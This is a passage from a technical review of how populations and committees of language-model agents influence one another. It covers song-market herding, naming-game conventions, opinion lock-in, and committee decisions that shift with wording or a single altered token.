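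A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. If songs' true shares are as unequal as in the average model's independent world, they have a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. If 30 agents recommend three songs each, their 90 recommendations measure those shares with a random error of about 1.5 points. Without any feedback, the correlation between early and later shares would then be about √(1.9² / (1.9² + 1.5²)), or 0.78. Under weak influence, the two groups of models averaged 0.88 and 0.87, only moderately higher.

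The same calculation for people gives about 0.3, because their tastes were less concentrated and 30 people downloaded only about 35 songs in total. The observed figure in experiment 1 was 0.316. Much of the gap between people and models under weak influence may therefore come from differences in how concentrated their tastes are and how many songs they endorse, rather than in how they respond to counts. The researchers could get an exact comparison from the independent worlds by correlating the shares among the first 30 of the 1,440 agents with those among the rest.

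A second complication is that feedback can amplify the agents' preferences in the same way in every world. Suppose a song gets 10 percent of choices when agents choose independently, and visible counts raise its share to 40 percent in all eight worlds. The first 30 agents already favour it, so early shares predict later ones very well, even though every world ends alike and the outcome did not depend on luck.

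Comparing the same song across worlds separates luck from taste. The comparison splits the variance of the later shares into a part that repeats across worlds and a part that does not.

1. Average each song's later share over the eight worlds. The variance of these 48 averages is the repeatable part. It includes appeal and any distortion that feedback produces every time.
2. Subtract its average from each song's share in each world. The variance of the remainders is the part that differs between worlds.
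3. Measure the same variance between independent groups of equal size. Only the excess over this sampling noise is due to feedback.
4. Subtract each song's average from its early shares too, and correlate the early remainders with the later ones. Taste drops out, because it is the same in every world. The square of this correlation is the fraction of the difference between worlds that the first 30 agents predict.

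With only eight worlds, each average in step 1 still contains an eighth of the luck, so the repeatable part comes out slightly too large. The correlation in step 4 shows only that the early lead predicts the later one. Proving that it causes the later one would again require forcing the early choices.

Hashemi and colleagues did not publish this decomposition, but their correlations with appeal limit how much of the variance can be due to luck. A song's appeal is the same in all eight worlds, so the variance it explains must belong to the repeatable part. For GPT-5 under strong influence, appeal explains 66 percent of the variance, so differences between worlds can account for at most the other 34 percent. The limit is 31 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 39 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69 percent for people and 99 percent for Gemma 3 4B. The limit for people is especially loose because it includes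 a lot of sampling noise.

Even with a limit of 99 percent, luck could have played no part if feedback pushed every world towards the same unappealing songs. This is unlikely for the non-reasoning models as a group, because their high values of U mean that their worlds mostly recommended different songs from one another. Early accidents probably decided most of the outcome for the weakest models and less than half of it for the three strongest.

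### Temperature and the number of songs read

Lowering the sampling temperature did not reduce the divergence between worlds. The eight non-reasoning models had sampled their answers at temperature 1, so the researchers repeated the strong-influence worlds of all eight at 0.7, with new independent worlds for comparison. Divergence from the baseline rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, and U rose from 2.92 to 3.06 percentage points. The ranking of the models by divergence stayed the same.

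Urn functions suggest why making each choice less random may not make runs more alike. At temperature T, a model picks each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. Suppose agents at temperature 1 picked songs exactly in proportion to their popularity, as in Pólya's urn. At temperature 0.7 they would follow the power rule with α = 1/0.7, or about 1.4, under which one song eventually gets every new pick. Lowering the temperature can therefore make agents favor a song more strongly when it has only a small lead.

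When each agent could read 12 songs instead of four, mean divergence over all 13 models fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. U fell from 2.39 to 2.01 points. With a quarter of the list to read, an agent can include less popular songs as well as the leaders. But the reasoning models still diverged much less than the others (0.31 against 1.03), and every influence condition was still more unpredictable than every independent one.

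U rose from 8.6 to 13.0 times the independent baseline on average because the baseline shrank, not because U got worse. The baseline consists of sampling noise, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices. Reading three times as many songs should cut it by a factor of about 1.7, and it fell from 0.28 to 0.16 points. The ratio grows with the size of the experiment even if agents respond to one another exactly as before, so it is safer to report U and its baseline separately.

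The researchers did not test two larger features of real systems. Each population ran on one model, whereas working teams often combine several. The agents also shared only counts, so none could explain its recommendation or persuade another by argument. Hashemi and colleagues expect that conversation, or rewards for agreement, could make errant cascades more likely. Judging by the urn models, a good argument could also end such a cascade.

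### More capable models and the majority

Models with higher general capability tended to be less susceptible. The researchers measured capability with the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines scores on agentic tasks, coding, general problems and scientific reasoning. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between index score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The correlations between index score and U relative to the baseline were −0.73 and −0.72, respectively.

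The trend could have several causes, because the higher-scoring models also tend to be the reasoning models. Neither the score nor the reasoning mode alone predicts susceptibility. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models that score 19, but under strong influence the correlation between shares and appeal was 0.39 for GPT-5 nano and 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Haiku 4.5, run without reasoning, scores 24 and had a correlation of 0.67.

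The strongest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores 48. By 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 66, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis reports that the same model scores 53 on version 4.3 of the index. Later versions use harder tests, so scores from different versions are not comparable. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested models such as GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 in the song market, so extending the trend to them would be a guess.

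These models do still follow others when tested one answer at a time. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six of them to fill the gap in sentences such as one about a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly good. They first sampled each model 100 times to find the words it preferred. They then offered it two of those words, along with two others that fitted the gap but changed the meaning of the sentence. They also told the model that the other participants had all chosen whichever of its two preferred words it chose less often. With ten participants, the model's use of that word rose by 49 percentage points on average, ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant raised it by 22 points on average, and going from five to ten made little difference.

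If the response were linear, these figures would give a lower limit for the copying probability b. When the displayed share is 100 percent, the increase equals b times the share of choices that the word did not already have, so b would be at least 0.33 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For van de Rijt's participants, b was about 0.3 on a different kind of question. But a unanimous majority tests the urn function only at a displayed share of 100 percent, and whether a song market of these models would lock in depends on how they respond to smaller leads.

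That response may also depend on the size of the counts as well as on the shares. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, which used the small model Mistral 7B, an agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same proportion, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Counts in a song market grow from single digits into the hundreds during one run, so an urn function measured with small counts could be wrong later in the same world.

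Greater capability has the opposite effect when neither option is better. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), had groups of agents choose repeatedly between two options with no reason to prefer either. They described how strongly each model follows the majority by a number β, the *majority force*. If x is the share of the group that holds an opinion, an agent adopts it with probability ½[1 + tanh(β(2x − 1))]. The slope of this function at an even split is β, so an even split becomes unstable when β exceeds 1, the same threshold as in an urn. In groups of 50, the more advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, followed the majority more strongly than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The first two reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, and the other two never did.

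Newer models show the same pattern. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of meaningless five-letter labels and asked them to say one. In the three open-weight model families measured, larger models repeated the majority label more often than its share of their memory, and this tendency was stronger in them than in smaller models.

The two trends are compatible if capable models follow others mainly when they would otherwise be indifferent. The sentence experiment partly supports this. The average increase of 49 points was for words the model already used by itself. For words it had never used, the increase was 30 points if the meaning was close to its favourite word, 24 if it was somewhat different, and zero if it was far away. The song market lies between these cases, since a model prefers some titles to others but has no strong reason to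 reject most of them. When the labels are meaningless, agents have almost no preference, so they have little to base a choice on except what other agents chose.

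## Naming games: when larger populations make runs agree

In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and each tries to say the same word as its partner. Any word will do, so agents have little to go on except one another's choices. Although nobody asks them to agree as a group, whole populations usually settle on one word, which researchers call a *convention*. Replicate runs can settle on different words, but adding agents often makes all runs end on the same one. Adding participants to a Pólya urn, by contrast, does not bring its runs closer together.

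### The rules and the first experiment

With language models, one encounter goes as follows.

1. The software picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent reads the rules, the allowed words in random order, and a record of its own last five encounters: the word it chose, its partner's word and the points it scored.
3. Both choose at the same time. If the words match, each gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
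4. Each agent adds the encounter to its memory and forgets the oldest one if it now has more than five.

The prompt describes a two-player game and does not mention a larger population. All agents start with an empty memory, so their first choices are independent and serve as the baseline.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) were the first to show that language models form conventions this way, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They gave groups of 24 agents ten letters to choose from. With three of the four models, the groups agreed on a letter within 15 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Some letters won far more often than others, although in the standard theoretical model each would win equally often. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, whose first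 choices showed no detectable preference.

To find the source of this *collective bias*, Flint Ashery and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 70B through its first three choices between Q and M. It chose M first 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. At the second choice, it nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so the letters remained about equally common. A difference appeared at the third choice, when agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8 percent of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the probability of choosing M was 56.3 percent, and the two failure histories account for about four fifths of the excess over 50 percent. From then on, agents encountered and matched on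 M more often, which strengthened its lead.

### Thousands of runs from stored probabilities

Calling a model for every choice limits the number of agents and runs. A run of 1,000 agents over 20 rounds takes 40,000 calls. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) presents a way around these limits.

An agent's choice depends only on its memory, and with two words, each remembered encounter has four possible forms. A memory of up to five encounters can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. The researchers prompted the model with each state and converted its scores for the two words into probabilities. A simulated agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and uses them to draw a word. The runs still differ by chance, but they need no further calls to the model.

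Flint and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, using eleven word pairs, most of them from a benchmark of social stereotypes. They considered a population to have reached agreement when 98 percent of its recent encounters were matches.

In the supplement to their 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues describe two checks of the shortcut, neither of which used GPT-4o. In the first, they had Phi-4 write 1,000 full answers for each of the 64 possible full memories, using the words "his" and "her" and a memory of three encounters. The answers differed from the stored probabilities at the 5 percent significance level in 4 of the 64 cases, and chance alone would produce about three. In the second, they ran whole populations with live calls, for two word pairs with Phi-4 and one with Llama, and each word won about as often as in the simulations. The second check is coarser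 because each population size had only 50 live runs with Phi-4 and 20 with Llama, so the standard errors could be as large as 7 and 11 percentage points.

### From near coin toss to certainty

A GPT-4o agent with an empty memory is equally likely to choose "White" or "African". Populations of GPT-4o agents nevertheless settle on "African" more often than "White", and they do so more often as the population grows.

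| Agents | Runs in which "African" won | Unpredictability (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 100%, rounded | 0.00 |

The last column is calculated from the win rates. These runs all end in agreement, so the final share of "African" is either 0 or 1. Two runs differ by 1 if different words won and by 0 otherwise. For a win rate of p, different words win with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected difference is also 2p(1 − p). Its maximum is 0.5, when p = 0.5.

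The size of random fluctuations roughly explains these figures. If "African" has a fixed advantage, "White" wins only when chance overcomes it. Chance variation in the shares of N agents shrinks as 1/√N, so the advantage, measured in standard deviations, grows as √N. A win rate of 72 percent with 10 agents corresponds to an advantage of 0.58 standard deviations. With 100 agents, the advantage would be 1.84 standard deviations and the win rate 97 percent. With 1,000 agents, it would be 5.8, and "White" would win about three runs in a billion. By the same rule, a word with half the advantage would need four times as many agents to win as reliably.

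Flint and colleagues found a threshold population size above which every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. This held across models and word pairs, but the threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may have different thresholds.

The very low threshold for Llama fits a later result. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same stored probabilities for a population of 10,000 Llama agents that all started with the word "short". The population abandoned the word without outside pressure. If agents drop a word even when all of them use it, that word is unlikely to win by chance.

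### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

Interaction can amplify agents' initial preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. With "American" and "Mexican", Llama and GPT-4o agents both lean towards "Mexican" at first, and groups of 24 choose it even more often. With "White" and "African", agents of both models start out neutral but develop a preference as they interact. With "straight" and "gay", agents of both models initially favour "straight", but groups of 24 settle on "gay" more often.

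The reversal in Llama appears only in groups of six or more. An evaluator who tested four such agents and then deployed forty would see the usual outcome reverse, even with the same model and prompt.

First choices are also a poor guide to differences between models. For "her" and "his", the four models have nearly identical first choices, yet populations of QwQ and Phi-4 favour "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama favour "his". The standard theoretical naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, can only amplify an existing preference. A population can reverse that preference only if its agents' preferences change with their memories, as language models' preferences do.

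Flint and colleagues call these gaps between individual and collective preferences *collective misalignment*. They make no claim about which word is better by human standards.

### Two possible endings and one starting point

To explain why large populations are so predictable, Flint and colleagues derived a *mean-field equation*, which describes an infinitely large population in which anyone can meet anyone. Let x_k be the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k. Let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

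dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term removes agents from state k as they have new encounters. The double sum adds the agents that arrive in state k, over all possible pairings. Because the equation has no random term and every agent starts with an empty memory, it gives only one path.

That path leads to one outcome, but others may exist. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the preprint's calculations show that full agreement on either word is stable, so a population that already agreed on "White" would tend to keep it. A population with empty memories starts in the basin of attraction for "African".

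Passaro and colleagues measured how firmly populations keep such a word by adding committed agents, which always say the other one. In populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents where any two could meet, committed agents had to make up about 10 percent of the population to overturn the less favoured word and 17 percent to overturn the favoured one (medians over the word pairs). Large runs of GPT-4o therefore agree because they all start from the same state, even though the population can lock in to either word.

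Random deviations from the equation's path are larger in a small population. If one word becomes more common than the others early on, it soon fills most agents' memories, and the group can agree on it within a few rounds. Such a large deviation is very unlikely in a large population.

Large Llama populations never settle on one word when the choice is between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more"; both words stay in use. For "less" and "more", the equation shows that full agreement on either word is unstable, so the population moves away from it.

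### Why more participants help here but not in the urn

Extra participants in a Pólya urn choose after earlier draws have largely settled each color's share, so they only lengthen the end of the run. In the naming game, every agent makes its first choice with an empty memory, so extra agents add independent choices near the start and make the early shares less variable. The equivalent change to an urn would be to add starting balls.

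Forgetting also matters, because a naming-game agent replaces its whole memory every five encounters, which lets a small advantage for one word build up round after round. In an urn, by contrast, an early lead becomes ever harder to undo. Finite memory helps push each run to complete agreement on some word, but it does not by itself make different runs settle on the same word. If the winning word varied, complete agreement within each run would make the runs differ more.

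The same word wins across runs because it has an advantage. If two words were exactly symmetrical, the mean-field equation would keep an infinite population balanced forever, but in a finite one a small fluctuation would eventually grow until one word took over. Each word would win half the runs, so U would be 0.5 at any finite population size. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, no word pair was symmetrical enough to keep splitting the runs at the largest population sizes, but QwQ's threshold of 10,000 shows that some pairs come close.

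The number of agents is thus a poor predictor of how repeatable a system's outcome is, unless one also knows when the agents choose. If a thousand agents each form a first view before hearing from the others, the random differences between their views largely cancel out. But the first few agents can influence the rest if agents arrive one by one and see a running tally, as in the song market.

The effect of population size can persist even when agents communicate more richly. Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices and remembered their partners' reasons. Larger groups again agreed on the same word more often, although the cost of model calls limited the size of the groups.

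### The same agents on a network

These results assume that any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues placed agents with the same stored probabilities on networks, in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement on every network. In 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs on every network.

The other two combinations both involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with larger populations. When each agent had four fixed contacts, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 percent with 10,000 and 100 percent with 100,000. Larger populations made the runs more alike in both settings, but on opposite words. The network is part of the configuration, so replicate runs on one network may not predict the outcome on another.

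Fixed contacts can also produce agreement where free mixing prevents it. Llama populations always agreed on "young" or "old" when each agent had four fixed contacts. As with free mixing, they failed to agree when the researchers reshuffled the contacts before every encounter, so agreement depended on agents repeatedly meeting the same partners.

### Populations that keep an opinion they would not have chosen

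De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied populations that do not start from scratch. Their 50 agents began with a mix of two opinions. They then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns. The study covered nine models and 100 opinion pairs, on topics from immigration policy to pizza versus pasta.

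If x is the share of agents that hold opinion A, an agent chose A with a probability close to

½[1 + tanh(β(2x − 1 + h))].

Here β is again the majority force, which must exceed 1 for a population to be able to settle on either side. The new term h measures the agents' own preference and is positive if they favour A. A preference for A weakens the state in which most agents hold B, and a strong enough preference removes it. That state survives as long as h is below

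√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The last column of the table gives the probability that an agent chooses A when the others are evenly split and its preference is at this limit, the strongest at which a population can still stay on B.

| Majority force (β) | Limit on h | Probability of choosing A at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

With a majority force of 3, agents that choose A nine times out of ten when the group is evenly split can still stay on B once most of the group holds B.

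Populations of Gemma 3 27B behaved this way on the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When agents started evenly split, all 25 runs settled on the first opinion. When 70 percent of agents started with the second, the runs split between the two opinions, and when 90 percent did, virtually all runs stayed with the second. Gemma populations always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", even when a large majority started with "fossil fuels". Llama 3.1 8B populations always returned to their preferred opinion on the gender pair.

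The formula predicts that, for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, Gemma 3 27B populations could stay stuck on the opinion they prefer less. The figure was about 60 percent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 random pairs per model by starting 95 percent of the agents on the less preferred opinion. It correctly predicted for which pairs the population would stay there and for which it would return to the preferred opinion. Rewording the prompt's introduction shifted β and h enough to move some pairs from one group to the other.

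The researchers varied the group size from 20 to 500 for three models and three opinion pairs, and found that larger groups were no safer. As groups grew, the majority force stayed the same or rose, while the agents' own preference tended to weaken. Random fluctuations also shrink in larger groups, so these groups are less likely to move away from the majority opinion by chance. Larger groups therefore produce more repeatable outcomes here as well, but which outcome they repeat depends on how they start.

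The researchers imposed these tilted starts, so the experiment does not show how often a population would reach one by accident, but it does show that a temporary influence can have a lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents to the 50 regular ones. The added agents always supported the less preferred side of the gender pair, and the regular agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the added agents were removed. On the energy question, even 225 such agents produced only a temporary change. An evaluation that always starts from an even split or an empty memory would miss this difference between the two questions, however many replicate runs it included.

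### When every agent makes the same first choice

The argument that early accidents cancel out in large groups depends on agents' first choices varying independently. Agents that run on the same model with the same prompt may all make the same choice. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reports this in a search task. Sixteen agents, all running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, looked for the highest payoff on a 101-by-101 grid over 15 rounds. Each agent saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours.

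Over 480 games, the agents made 7,680 first choices, and 7,677 of these were the exact centre of the grid. The sixteen agents in a game therefore usually learned the payoff of only one point in the first round, when they could have learned sixteen payoffs. Adding agents would not have helped, because each would have started at the same point.

He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking each agent to choose its first point at random. The average payoff over the whole game rose by 9.44 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Groups found a payoff of at least 99 in 62 to 76 percent of games, depending on the difficulty of the grid, up from 25 to 54 percent. The choice of communication network mattered much less, with a range of under 3 points across the eight networks.

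The start at the centre is an early anchor that involves almost no chance. Every replicate run shares it, so comparing replicate runs would not reveal its effect, just as identical runs in Arthur's model can all adopt the worse technology. He and colleagues could measure the effect because they changed only the first choices.

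## AI committees: different decisions without any randomness

A committee of language models can be repeatable and still reach a decision that depends on how the case happens to be worded. Shimao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* by removing all randomness from a committee and then rewording the case it had to decide.

Five agents spend 20 rounds discussing a policy question with three options. There are 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In one, a country chooses between single-payer health insurance, a public option alongside private plans, and regulated competing insurers. A round goes as follows.

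1. Each agent reads the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and the last 15 arguments, which is three rounds' worth.
2. It writes an argument and a line of numbers that shows how strongly it prefers each option.
3. A program reads the numbers and adds them to the table. After round 20, a voting rule produces the decision.

In the deterministic setting, all five agents used the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. The model ran on one GPU with fixed software settings and always chose its highest-scoring token, and exact reruns produced identical records. Shimao and colleagues then prepared 20 wordings of each scenario, checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same, and changed nothing else. The discussions diverged over the rounds and often ended in different recommendations.

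They measure this by *decision fragility*, the proportion of wordings that do not lead to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.60 means only 8 of the 20 wordings lead to that decision. With three options, the most common decision must come from at least 7 wordings, so fragility cannot exceed 0.65.

Strictly speaking, the 20 wordings are 20 configurations, because the prompt is part of the configuration. Replicate runs of any one of them would all agree, and unpredictability (U) would be zero. But someone who writes up a case for a committee does not intend their choice of synonyms to decide the outcome, so for them the wording is as accidental as a random draw.

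### How fast the discussions separate

To track how far the runs separate over time, Shimao and colleagues average the five agents' preferences in each round. If one run's average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another's is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. *D(t)* is the mean of this distance over all pairs of runs in round t.

If the distance grows by the same percentage in every round, then D(t) = D(0) × e^(λt), and the logarithm of D(t) rises in a straight line with slope λ. The researchers estimate λ by fitting such a line to rounds 3 to 20. The distance doubles every ln 2/λ ≈ 0.693/λ rounds. Among committees of commercial models that discussed health insurance at temperature 0, the highest rate was 0.0947, which doubles the distance in about 7 rounds. The lowest was 0.0221, which takes about 31 rounds, longer than the whole discussion.

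This growth has to stop because each run's preferences are shares that add up to 1. The distance between two runs is at most √2, or about 1.41, which they reach when each puts its full preference on a different option. With 20 runs and only three options, some pairs must be closer than that, so D(t) cannot exceed 0.99. At the highest growth rate, D(t) would rise from 0.1 to this limit in 24 rounds.

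The rate λ is modeled on the Lyapunov exponent, which mathematicians use to identify chaos. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a vanishingly small initial difference grows over unlimited time, but a committee runs for only 20 rounds, and rewording a text is a larger change. So Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. They also do not claim that all committees are unstable.

A positive λ does not show that the distance between runs grows exponentially. If each run drifted by independent random steps, the distance would grow as the square root of the number of rounds, and the same fit to rounds 3 to 20 would give λ = 0.051. If the distance grew by an equal amount in every round, the fit would give 0.10. The reported rates are therefore compatible with small differences that add up rather than compound. In the deterministic setting, no new noise enters, but every agent rereads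 the altered scenario in every round, so the altered wording can shift the discussion again each time.

### Commercial models at temperature 0

In the other setting, Shimao and colleagues repeated runs with identical prompts on commercial models at temperature 0. These runs share one configuration but differ because hosted models do not always return the same text. They ran each type of committee about 20 times. Some committees used GPT-4.1-mini for all five agents, while others mixed five models from four companies. In some committees, each agent had its own role and instructions: chair, welfare, rights, equity or security.

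| Committee on health insurance | λ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds |

Roles raised the rate by 0.032 when all agents used one model, and mixing models raised it by 0.073 when there were no roles. If the two effects added up, a mixed committee with roles would have a rate of 0.127. The actual rate was 0.0519, so roles made the mixed committees more stable.

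These rates are imprecise. On one of the immigration scenarios, the researchers ran the one-model committee with roles at eight temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and λ varied between 0.040 and 0.097 with no trend. If temperature made no difference, that scatter implies a standard error of about 0.02 for a rate from 20 runs. So the effect of mixing models is probably real, but the effect of roles on health insurance could be noise. The shortfall from 0.127 is about twice its standard error.

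Roles did not have a consistent effect across the 12 scenarios. At temperature 0, λ averaged 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without, but roles raised it in only six scenarios. The comparison between mixed and single-model committees also does not isolate the effect of mixing, because the mixed committee replaced four of the five copies of GPT-4.1-mini with other models. On the immigration scenario, committees without roles had a rate of 0.0045 with GPT-4.1-mini and between 0.031 and 0.069 with each of four other models. A mixed committee may therefore diverge faster partly because its members are individually less stable.

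The decision matters more to a user than the distance. In the immigration scenario with roles, 9 of 20 runs at temperature 0 did not reach the most common decision, so two runs picked at random would disagree at least 52 percent of the time. Without roles, all 20 runs agreed, and a majority formed in the first round. Raising the temperature to 0.7 changed little. With roles, 8 of 20 runs differed from the most common decision, and without roles, none did.

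Shimao and colleagues then removed the special instructions of one role at a time. Removing the chair's instructions had the largest effect, lowering λ from 0.084 to 0.030, and all 20 runs reached the same decision. With its instructions, the chair had changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while every other role averaged less than one change. But without them, the committee typically needed 16 rounds to form a majority instead of two. A lower growth rate also does not guarantee more consistent decisions. Removing the rights role's instructions lowered λ to 0.071, yet half of those runs departed from the most common decision.

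Shortening the memory from 15 arguments to three slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. Three arguments are less than one round, so an agent no longer sees everything the other agents have just said. The slower divergence fits the idea that runs diverge because agents keep responding to earlier messages. But a shorter memory also limits the exchange of reasons that a committee is supposed to provide, and the researchers describe how to preserve useful diversity of reasoning as an open design problem.

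The commercial setting is poorly suited to studying the effect of wording. Shimao and colleagues gave the immigration committee six versions of the same text, including a formal, a legalistic and a conversational one. Four versions led to one option and two to another, and the researchers take this as evidence that surface framing affects the outcome. But identical prompts had already produced a minority decision in 45 percent of runs, so two out of six is no more than we would expect if wording had no effect. The deterministic setting avoids this problem.

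### Changing one token and replaying the rest

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) made a single change inside a run and left the prompts alone, whereas rewording a scenario alters the prompt in every round. Using the same small model and the health insurance scenario, they first confirmed that a replay reproduced the original tokens. They then briefly disturbed the model's internal numbers while it was writing one token and checked whether the next ten tokens differed.

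Whether the text changed depended on how close the model had been to choosing another token. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 percent) when the two best tokens had nearly equal scores, and in none of 2,560 trials when the best token had a clear lead. Some disturbances were as large as the internal signal, but even with the two largest sizes excluded, the text changed in 3.7 percent of trials at near-ties and in none elsewhere. Disturbances that pushed the scores closer together changed the text in 43 percent of trials, while disturbances of equal size that pushed them apart changed it in 2.5 percent.

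The researchers continued 15 of the changed discussions to round 20. The text stayed different in all 15, but preferences or the decision differed in only four, and the final decision in three. As a control, they continued 16 discussions without any disturbance, and all 16 matched the originals exactly.

This is the clearest evidence that one altered token can change a committee's decision when nothing else differs. Most of the changes did not affect the decision, because later agents ignored the altered passage or reached the same preferences anyway. The rate of three in 15 does not estimate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers selected cases in which the text had already changed. Their disturbances also do not imitate ordinary rounding errors.

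### Debates whose runs draw together

Repeated runs do not always diverge. In *Modeling Multi-Agent LLM Debates Through Damped Ordinary Differential Equations*, Mascagni, Agosta and colleagues had two or three agents debate deliberately neutral choices, such as left hand or right hand, for 40 rounds. They used four small models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and typically repeated each debate 50 times.

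They represent a debate by the share of all responses so far that supported each option, plot these shares as a point, and measure how widely the points of different runs scatter. Between the second turn and the last, the scatter shrank in 11 of 14 combinations of model and debate type, stayed the same in one and grew in two. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 0.42 to 0.16 in debates with two agents and two options. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.14 to 0.24 in debates with three agents and three options.

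The scatter narrows partly because, as in an urn, each new response moves a cumulative share less than the one before. If all responses were independent, the scatter would shrink by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, between turns 2 and 40. In the debates with two agents and two options, it shrank by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.6, which suggests that early differences between runs persisted. These results do not contradict those of Shimao and colleagues, who measure current preferences, which can keep changing late in a discussion.

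### What interaction adds to one model's sensitivity

A committee's decision may change with the wording only because each member's own answer would. Measuring how much the discussion adds to this sensitivity requires an independent baseline, in which each agent judges each of the 20 wordings once, without discussion, and a vote combines the judgments. If these votes are as sensitive to wording as the committee's decisions, the discussion has added nothing. The committee experiments lack this baseline, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai state that their results do not isolate amplification by the group.

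One-shot judgments are often fairly stable. When four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged written dilemmas one at a time, surface changes to the text reversed 7.5 percent of their verdicts. Verdicts also changed on 4 to 13 percent of exact repeats, so most of those reversals could be noise. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view reversed 24.3 percent of verdicts. These figures come from different tasks and models than the committee's, so subtracting them from the committee's fragility would not measure the effect of discussion.

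A two-player game comes closer to the necessary comparison. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told agents to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. They wrote these instructions, called the *persona*, as prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the bulleted list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points compared with prose.

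*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study by the same team, reports a fall of 75.2 points, from 98.2 to 23.0 percent. The prose and the list differ slightly in wording as well as layout, so the list and the table make a cleaner comparison. Both contain the same four phrases, and the table only adds labels. Cooperation with the table was still about 97 percent, 74 points higher than with the list.

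Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that copies its opponent's last move. The next table gives the size of the change in cooperation, in percentage points. For the simple programs, the figure is the average over all four.

| Model | Prose or list, against programs | Prose or list, against a copy | Prose or table, against programs | Prose or table, against a copy |
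|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
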